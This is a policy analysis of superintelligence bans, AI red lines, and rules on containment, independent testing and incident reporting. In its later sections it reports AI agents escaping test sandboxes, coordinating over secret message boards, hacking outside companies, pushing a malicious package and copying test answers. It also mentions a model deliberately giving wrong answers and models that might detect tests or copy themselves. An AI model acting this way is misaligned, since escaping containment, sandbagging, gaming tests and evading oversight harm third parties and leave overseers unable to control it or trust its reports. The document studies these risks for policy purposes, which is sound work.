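A company might train a model to write better software and find that it has also become much better at breaking into computer networks. Even without intending to build a superintelligence, the company could commit an offence through recklessness. Because a precursor skill had improved, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. The prosecutor would then have to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable expert would have stopped. Evidence that the company had ignored the government's required precautions would normally be enough to show this.

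The company could point to extra precautions, but those meant to manage a superintelligence safely after building it would not help its case, however good they were. The draft therefore turns the premise that nobody can control such a system into a rule of evidence.

The required precautions would affect much of ordinary development. Companies would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for precursor skills. They would also have to identify and manage harmless-looking abilities that might carry over into dangerous ones. Programming is an example, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it can also find ways to attack it. The draft puts some limits on the government by requiring the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament which dangers the precautions address and why they go no further than necessary, and to review that explanation at least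 every six months.

The ban on automated research could be easier to avoid. It applies only if an AI determines or materially influences the direction of the work and no person has approved that direction before each material stage. Two companies could therefore run almost the same experiments, one legally and one illegally, because only the first had a manager approve the plans. If an AI produced fifty plans a day, the manager might sign them without reading them. A regulator would have to decide what counts as real approval, or companies could comply just by signing forms.

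British law could cover only part of the industry. The draft's offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. London-based Google DeepMind would still be covered if it rented computers abroad but did much of its research in Britain. A model trained entirely in California would be outside the law. For that reason, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year. The government would also have to prepare a plan for a superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world and rehearse it every six months.

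The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, which an MP brings forward without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely succeed because ministers control most of the time for debate. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel hopes his will force the government "to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and he wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

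He also cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who have recognised superintelligence as a security threat and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Such regulation would fall short of a ban, so some of them may not support his bill.

Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed a smaller measure, amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A shutdown power is more likely to be adopted than a ban, because a government can accept it without promising to stop anyone's research.

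In February 2026 the previous government told the House of Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament. Andy Burnham's government speaks more urgently about the danger, but his proposed compact for the G20 does not include a ban on superintelligence either.

### The American bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

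The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply above 10^25 operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan reports. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before starting development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific experts would advise the department. Violators would face long prison terms.

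The bill's sponsors presumably expect a department that shares their concerns, but the pause depends on staffing. This gives a good deal of power to the president, who appoints the heads of federal departments, and to the Senate, which must confirm them. A president who wanted the pause to end could choose someone who would hire quickly and write weak rules. Opponents of AI in the Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm anyone.

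The ban on superintelligence has no such end date. It also lacks the two exit conditions in FLI's October 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public support, so Congress would have to change the law even if both were met. FLI's version is more flexible in principle, but the difference may be small in practice, because nobody has created a procedure for declaring its conditions met and legislators would probably have to vote in either case.

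The department would monitor models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence already built, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Destroying a superintelligence would be simple if the only copy of its weights were in one data centre, but on the supporters' own assumptions, it might not cooperate. The department would therefore do far more good before a superintelligence existed than after.

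The bill would also direct American diplomats to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Concerns about competition are a much weaker objection to the permanent ban alone if superintelligence would escape its makers' control, because a country would then lose nothing by declining to build it. A government that expected to control its superintelligence would still think the ban helped its rivals.

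Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

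### A ban on something that doesn't exist yet

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have no measure as clear as the 14-day limit that the Warnock committee recommended for embryo research. The definitions they have tried cover different AI systems.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | A system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
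| US bill, summary of 3 September | A system that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; or one that could disempower humanity |
| US bill, release of 23 September | A system that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Kill-switch amendment | AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and "upend international stability" |
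| ControlAI's draft bill | AI that could seriously damage British security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |

The two American versions are only twenty days apart but differ greatly. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced the first version, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that equals humans across most kinds of mental work. If he was right, Astra matched humans across a broad range of tasks, and the first version would have banned it. The later version requires a system to *exceed* humans across *most* domains, so it is less likely to cover existing models. Brockman had a commercial reason to praise his product, but under either version, such claims would be evidence that the ban applies to the company's model.

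A narrow AI that could disable every police and military network in Britain would fall under ControlAI's draft, which uses power as its criterion. The October statement would not cover it, because the system would fail at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI's criterion seems better suited to preventing a catastrophe, but it is harder to test. An examiner can give a model a thousand exam questions, but nobody can safely test whether it would defeat the army.

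Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Donald Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A court would apply the definition in the statute, but voters may reasonably wonder why Congress wants to ban "superintelligence" when official documents use that term for all AI.

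Any workable ban on superintelligence depends on warning signs. Roll Call reports that the American bill lists three "superintelligence precursor characteristics": a capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The sponsors' release adds the ability to develop new AI in place of humans, and includes resistance to shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities the department would order removed. These are all sensible concerns, but read broadly, they would also cover a lot of current research.

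| Warning sign | Why it is alarming | Current work that a broad reading could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design weapons | One person could kill a great many others | Models that design vaccines or predict whether a chemical is toxic |
| Deceiving humans | Developers can no longer trust test results | Experiments in which researchers make a model lie to learn how to detect it |
| Modifying its own functions | Safeguards could disappear after approval | Systems that keep learning after release, or that edit their own software tools |
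| Developing new AI in place of humans | Progress could outrun human supervision | Software that automatically tunes the training of other models |
| Subverting shutdown commands | People lose their last means of control | Experiments that check whether a model resists being switched off |
| Carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks | The system could escape and spread | Models that security companies train to find weaknesses with the owner's permission |

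The entry on deception is the most problematic. In a 2024 Apollo Research experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to protect its abilities, so it already had some capacity to deceive humans. A literal ban on that capacity would cover a two-year-old model and probably most of its successors. It could also stop safety research on deception, which requires models that deceive.

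Accounts of the American bill differ on what a warning sign would trigger. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, Stan describes self-modification as something for the department to watch for, and according to the release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A broad list would do little harm if a sign led only to closer inspection, but if a sign made the model illegal, the list would have to be precise, with a stated level of ability for each entry and an exemption for safety research.

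An older, less restrictive Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have a federal evaluation programme study several types of adverse incident. One type is "scheming behavior", which includes deceiving human operators and hiding true capabilities, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The programme would give officials evidence about warning signs before Congress decided what to ban. Supporters of an immediate ban would reply that the evidence might arrive too late.

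The definitional objection is therefore serious but doesn't rule out a ban. Lawmakers regularly prohibit steps towards a harm when acting after the harm would be too late, such as possessing bomb-making materials with intent to use them. But a ban on superintelligence can't be as narrow as its supporters suggest, because to be effective it has to restrict some work on ordinary AI. Officials will have to decide how much.

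### Congress after the November elections

In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won back both chambers. According to Landes, Democrats won both in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both bills were still in committee, and most American bills never get further.

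Sanders argued in his speech of 2 December that Congress could not wait. He called AI a national emergency and listed recent failures in air travel, banking and email, and a several-day outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He also cited an OpenAI agent's hack of Australia's healthcare system, which he described as the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. These incidents make a good case for stricter testing and security, but they are less direct evidence for a ban on superintelligence, since none of the systems involved was superintelligent.

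Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the session that starts in January 2027. Democratic committee chairs could then give it hearings and a vote, which Republican chairs had no reason to do. Passing it would be much harder. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and many Democrats may prefer a milder bill. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Unless he changes his mind, a federal ban before the next presidential election would need many Republican votes.

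## Red lines for AI uses and behaviour

A government that refuses to ban superintelligence might still agree to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons. Unlike a moratorium, such a red line lets developers lawfully continue other work indefinitely, as long as nobody crosses it.

Some red lines restrict how people use AI, and others restrict what the AI itself does. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, applies both kinds to impersonation. A ban on the use would prohibit a fraudster from telling a model to imitate somebody's daughter on the phone, even if the model can do it. A ban on the behaviour would require the developer to build a model that never claims to be human, whatever its user tells it. Police can enforce the ban on use only if they can find the fraudster. To comply with the ban on behaviour, engineers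 have to make a model refuse every time, which is much harder than making it refuse most of the time.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign that Maria Ressa announced in September 2025. More than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations have now signed, according to its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The individuals include 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

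The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Pachocki and Clinton signed as individuals, so their signatures don't bind their employers. PauseAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed.

The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers offer ten examples but endorse none of them, because they expect scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. The table lists each example with the closest rule or promise as of early December 2026.

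| Example of a red line | Kind | Nearest existing rule or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Use | The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control; no treaty |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Two more years of UN talks, with no promise of binding rules |
| Social scoring (rating people by their conduct) and mass surveillance | Use | A non-binding UNESCO recommendation of 2021; EU bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance |
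| Posing as a human without saying so | Use | A duty to disclose in EU law |
| Sexual images of children, and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | An EU ban on AI-generated child abuse material |
| Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | Use | An EU ban on subliminal manipulation |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Companies' own safety policies |
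| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Older treaties on biological and chemical weapons; companies' own safety policies |
| Copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation | Behaviour | No agreement between governments |
| Running on when people have lost control and can't switch it off | Behaviour | Developers' promise in the Paris Call to build ways to interrupt their models |

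Governments have done much more about AI uses than about AI behaviour, probably because a ban on a use resembles laws they already have. Most of the binding measures listed apply only in the European Union.

The organisers hoped that a group of willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. States could have endorsed initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva could have refined them in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would have allowed treaty negotiations to begin. Even if the plan had worked, negotiations would only have been starting at the deadline for an enforceable agreement.

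Governments have not reached that starting point. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He said AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful. Later that month CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which prioritises a limit on recursive self-improvement over the other red lines and urges governments to open negotiations immediately.

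November's Paris Call partly met the demand for red lines. The developers who signed it promised ways to interrupt their models and agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). But these are promises of good practice, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the document lacks means of enforcement. Later in November, António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing his proposed framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An enforceable agreement by the end of the year, about five weeks away, was almost impossible.

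### Keeping AI out of the nuclear launch decision

Guterres told the Security Council that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Few people would disagree, but a developer would still have to work out what this principle means for its product.

Suppose a defence ministry buys a model to search radar and satellite data for signs of a missile attack. To comply, the developer would write the ban into the contract and deliver the model without any connection that could send a launch order. The developer would also need to know what the ministry adds later, which is difficult on a secret network its engineers can't enter.

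Officers could test the finished system by simulating an attack and doing nothing. If the system still issues a valid launch order, the ministry has crossed the red line. This test is less useful if an officer always has to press a button, because an officer with six minutes to decide and a screen showing a 97% chance of attack may just agree. Exercises with false alarms would show how often officers overrule the machine. If they never do, the human decision is a formality. Only the ministry could run these tests, and no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners watch.

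If a ministry connects an AI model to its launch controls after delivery, the developer can cancel the contract but can't switch off a copy on the ministry's computers. The model may be working as its developer intended, and other customers could continue to use it safely. Only the ministry could fix the problem.

### Stopping a model from copying itself

A ban on self-replication would require far more work from the developer. According to the essay on the OECD's site, self-replication is easier to define than many other behaviours because copying involves identifiable actions. Even so, a law would have to specify what counts as a copy. AI agents routinely start more sessions of the same model to divide up a task, and banning that would stop a lot of ordinary work. A sensible definition might cover a model that sets up a working copy of its weights on another computer without a named person's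 approval.

The campaign's example is broader and would prohibit developing a system *capable* of copying itself without authorisation. Any model that operates a computer well could probably copy its weights if it had access to them, so this wording might ban most AI agents, including those that have never tried to copy themselves.

Under the narrower definition, a developer would keep the weights where the model can't read them, deny it the money and passwords to rent servers, and have staff approve and log every transfer. To test the model, evaluators could build a sealed imitation of the company's network, with weights the model can read and a server it can rent, and give the model routine tasks there. In some runs, they would let the model discover that staff plan to replace it. A working copy of the model on an unapproved machine would count as a breach.

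A model can pass safety tests and still cross a red line once it is in use. If a model copies itself in 0.3% of runs, it has about a 5% chance of not doing so in 1,000 independent runs (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If customers started a million similar sessions a day, the same rate would produce about 3,000 copies a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a copy, and a model that could detect the test could pass them all. Attackers also search for any instruction that gets round the safeguards, so even an accurate average rate is a poor guide to what they could make the model do.

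The essay puts the burden of proof on developers and concedes that they probably couldn't meet it for many current language models. If regulators applied that standard strictly, those models would have to stay off the market, and the red line would have much the same effect as a moratorium. Regulators could avoid this by accepting evidence about the safeguards around a model, because a company can show that a model cannot access its own weights much more easily than it can show that the model would never copy them.

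A model might start copying itself only after release, perhaps because a customer gives it a tool that nobody tested. A company that hosts the model can suspend access, return to an earlier version and change its passwords. It then has to find the copy, with help from whoever owns the computer, and that copy may have made others. If the developer has published the weights, it can only warn users, and any agent running on a user's machine may be able to read the weights. Nearly all the requirements in a rule for such models would therefore have to apply before publication.

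### What the European Union prohibits

The EU has gone furthest in turning red lines into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and live remote biometric identification by police. It also bans subliminal manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. An amending law extended the bans to AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Violations carry the Act's highest fines.

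The Next Web notes that these bans cover how people apply AI to other people, and that none limits a system's capabilities. A model that copied itself onto someone else's server would not breach Article 5, although the Act's separate duties for the largest models might apply.

Some of the bans also have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to search for a missing person, for example, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The Global Call's organisers define a red line as something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, so parts of Article 5 don't meet their definition. Governments negotiating a global treaty would probably ask for exceptions too, especially for their police and armed forces. The EU Act already exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

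### AI in the kill chain

The rights groups' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which the Association for Progressive Communications posted on its website in June 2026, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand covers remote biometric surveillance, large language models and software that suggests targets to a human officer. The statement also calls on companies that can't prevent abuses to turn down new military contracts and stop fulfilling existing ones.

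The joint statement calls for much more than a ban on autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the American defence department, according to the Global Call's website. The joint statement cites an NBC investigation which found that Anthropic's Claude nevertheless played a role in supporting American and Israeli attacks on Iran. A company can keep its promise about autonomous weapons and still let its AI support attacks in which a person gives the final order, which the signatories also want stopped.

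The UN talks in Geneva wouldn't settle that disagreement even if they succeeded. They concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets by themselves (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Campaigners had asked the November 2026 conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules that would prohibit some of these weapons and control others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

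Governments agreed to spend two years "elaborating" a possible accord on "killer robots". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

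Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a significant achievement. An expert group may now recommend a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). But the countries that objected this year can object again in 2028. Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did with land mines in 1997. Such a treaty might make the weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the armed forces that most want them.

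Armed forces may already be using autonomous weapons. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that people sent it towards the area and its onboard AI chose the target, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). The article proposes a narrower red line that would allow autonomous weapons but prohibit directing them at civilians. International law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so this would add little unless it came with technical standards and investigators. The drone contained an Nvidia chip that the company had not designed for weapons. Suppliers can refuse military contracts, but they may never learn who buys their parts on the open market.

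### Agreement first, detail later

One criticism of the Global Call is that so many people could sign it only because it leaves out the hard part, deciding exactly where to draw the lines. Pachocki and PauseAI, for example, would probably not draw the same line on self-improvement. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, offered a reply when the campaign began, saying that if nations can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI, "they must at least agree ..." (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

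The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk, including autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, came up independently at each of their workshops. This is weak evidence of agreement on prohibitions, because people can share a worry and still want different rules. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

Those talks do give Segerie some support. The expert group had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the November conference, but the major powers still refused to make it binding, and more precise wording would not have changed their minds.

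But a prohibition without detail is easy to sign and break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which the organisers cite as proof that rivals can cooperate, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 created a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

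The organisers could answer the criticism by drafting one red line in full. Self-replication would be a better choice than power-seeking, which is vaguer. The essay on the OECD's site suggests defining power-seeking as an action that makes an AI substantially more capable of achieving its goals, but on a broad reading that would include ordinary actions such as installing a spreadsheet program.

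## Independent testing, containment and incident reporting

A developer has to let a model try to copy itself or break into other computers under controlled conditions to find out whether it can. In 2026 several of these tests got out of control. Many scientists and some lawmakers now want rules that would let development continue under supervision. These rules would require developers to isolate dangerous models, let outsiders test them and report what went wrong.

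### How models escaped from their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. The agents got out, communicated through secret message boards and broke into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service, as dpa-AFX reported.

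METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Nobody had told them to attack a company, and their instructions did not mention Hugging Face.

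Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI employees had already warned managers about dangerous behaviour by the company's agents. Managers reportedly let the experiments continue to avoid delaying commercial plans. If so, a duty to act on such warnings or report them to a regulator might have helped as much as a better sandbox.

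Other developers disclosed similar failures:

- Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had hacked real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems.
- Meta's Muse Spark hacked an outside company after a similar mistake.
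- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.
- Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the limits of its sandbox and copied the test's answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Infobae reported that an OpenAI agent entered a public portal for health statistics in Australia without permission, and that there was no sign it reached personal information. Senator Bernie Sanders described the incident more dramatically, as a hack of the country's healthcare system. But independent researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the breach, according to El Cronista.

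The known damage was small in all these cases. Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves, because most of the runs may have had no open connection to exploit. SaportaReport describes another evaluation with a much higher rate. Researchers ran it 122 times on several models, and in ten of the runs, agents did things such as inventing fake identities, pursuing real people online and trying to get past real security barriers.

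The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that more escapes are likely, because robust containment will probably take years to build and AI is improving much faster than computer security. That seems right for the most capable models, but it doesn't excuse forgetting to disconnect a test environment.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The open letter of 13 October came out of conversations between AI researchers and security specialists, according to David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it (quoted in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The published list of signatories grew from 406 to 499 within a week. Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, it includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ron Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption.

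The signatories blame the developers more than the models. They call the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports, which is close to Yann LeCun's view that the failures were a matter of engineering. Nobody has to believe in a coming superintelligence to support what they ask for:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt containment systems that offer a high degree of assurance. At first, they should normally air-gap these models, which means disconnecting them from the internet and other outside networks.
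2. Governments and experts should help to set up an international body. It would standardise safe ways to give such models more access, including an internet connection, and would keep a record of containment failures.
3. Developers must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

To create an air gap, engineers put the model on machines with no wired or wireless link to the outside and bring in software on storage devices they have checked. This is fairly easy for a hacking test, because the testers can build an imitation company on the isolated network. Training an agent to shop or do research online would be much harder behind an air gap, and a company can't air-gap a product that its customers reach through the internet. The second recommendation therefore matters more in the long run than the first. For example,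 a common standard might let a programming agent download approved software but prevent it from uploading anything.

A proper air gap would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since the agents needed a network to reach the company. It should also have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins, provided the partner had disconnected its machines. A written policy would not have helped if nobody checked that they were disconnected. Air-gapping tests doesn't protect anyone from an agent that its developer deliberately releases with web access.

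Toby Walsh, an Australian AI scientist who signed the letter, compares the proposed registry to the investigation of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He adds that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations, according to the news site Arab 48. That should make the registry easier to negotiate than a treaty on licensing. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices when an airliner crashes, whereas OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. A registry would therefore need rules on what developers must record and how soon they must check it. It would also need to replace "eventually" with a date that gives victims time to repair the flaw but is still early enough for other developers to avoid it.

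The three recommendations include neither licences nor a power to stop a company. In 2024, a group that included Hinton and Bengio wanted both, along with security strong enough to resist state-backed hackers (SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*). The new letter may have attracted so many security specialists because its demands are more modest.

The proposed body did not exist when the letter appeared. The closest government idea is a "technology stability board" that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed with his G7 counterparts in September. BetaKit reports that it would regulate testing and release as well as collect incident reports, which would go further than the scientists' proposal. But China isn't in the G7, and a board without China would have had no right to a report on Kimi K3.

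In August, more than 100 businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published their own letter calling for a global effort to strengthen cyber defences, according to DW. In OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, they ask leaders to put "cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders". A hospital's security team can't defend a live network with a model that isn't connected to it, so the two letters will conflict until someone writes standards for connected models.

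### One model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue plans to build a model large enough to fall under every frontier AI law, and to sell it in Europe and throughout the United States.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires frontier AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they measure catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect their models' weights. New York's RAISE Act will require something similar from January 2027. In the EU, a company would notify the European Commission about its model, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives it four weeks from then to complete a safety framework. None of these places requires a regulator to approve the framework before training starts. PauseAI wants an international agency to do so, and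 the American superintelligence bill would give that job to a new federal department.

The scientists want the company to air-gap the model during training and internal testing if it could carry out cyberattacks. No law in Europe or the United States requires this. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it, but measures that keep intruders out don't necessarily keep the model contained. SB 53 comes closer because the company's framework must cover dangers from its internal use of the model, including the possibility that the model evades human oversight, though the company still chooses the precautions.

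The AI Act requires a company to evaluate its model and have people attack it to find weaknesses, but the company's own staff may do this. The code of practice also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already evaluated or the company can't find anyone qualified. Under SB 53, a company must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part, but it doesn't have to involve any.

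Illinois is stricter. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties, according to *AI: The Washington Report*, a law-firm newsletter of July 2026. A yearly audit is a good way to check whether a company keeps its promises, but it can miss some models. For example, an auditor who came in September 2026 would have found none of Google's four Gemini 4 models on sale.

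The original 2025 version of SB 813, a Californian measure by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers that volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in court. El Cronista calls SB 813 a law that can influence companies well beyond California.

When the model is ready, the company can release it without anybody's permission. It has to publish a report on the model under California law and send one to the Commission under the EU code. The table shows the position in December 2026.

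| Law or order | Main duty before or around release | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction and disclosure to the authorities; outside evaluators under the voluntary code | No, but the Commission can later order a withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure of a safety framework and a report on each new model | No |
| California, SB 813 (2025 version) | Optional private certification | No |
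| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure of a safety framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Optional government review | No, and the order rules it out |

China is the main exception. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, although the authorities are most concerned with political content.

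### Who would have had to report the Hugging Face attack

Deadlines for incident reports vary by jurisdiction and type of incident. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to fifteen days for some other harms. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

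The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did use secret message boards, but the company's lawyers could have disputed every other part of that clause.

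The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but the Act as a whole regulates products on the market, and one of the two models was unreleased. The scientists' proposal would leave little room for dispute, because any security incident with a containment failure would be reportable, whether or not anyone was injured. I expect this would lead to far more reports, many about minor faults, so the new body would need enough staff to sort them.

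Reporting also doesn't stop an attack in progress. Scientists, lawmakers and civil-society groups at an AI Safety Connect conference in September therefore asked for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms too, according to El Cronista. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but California's SB 53 grants no such power.

### Is the EU AI Act enough?

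Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to address risks from rogue AI (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). In her view, its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She can also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48.

The Commission has begun to use its powers. In late August it sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, and questions on copyright to about twenty. Virkkunen told reporters that it enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

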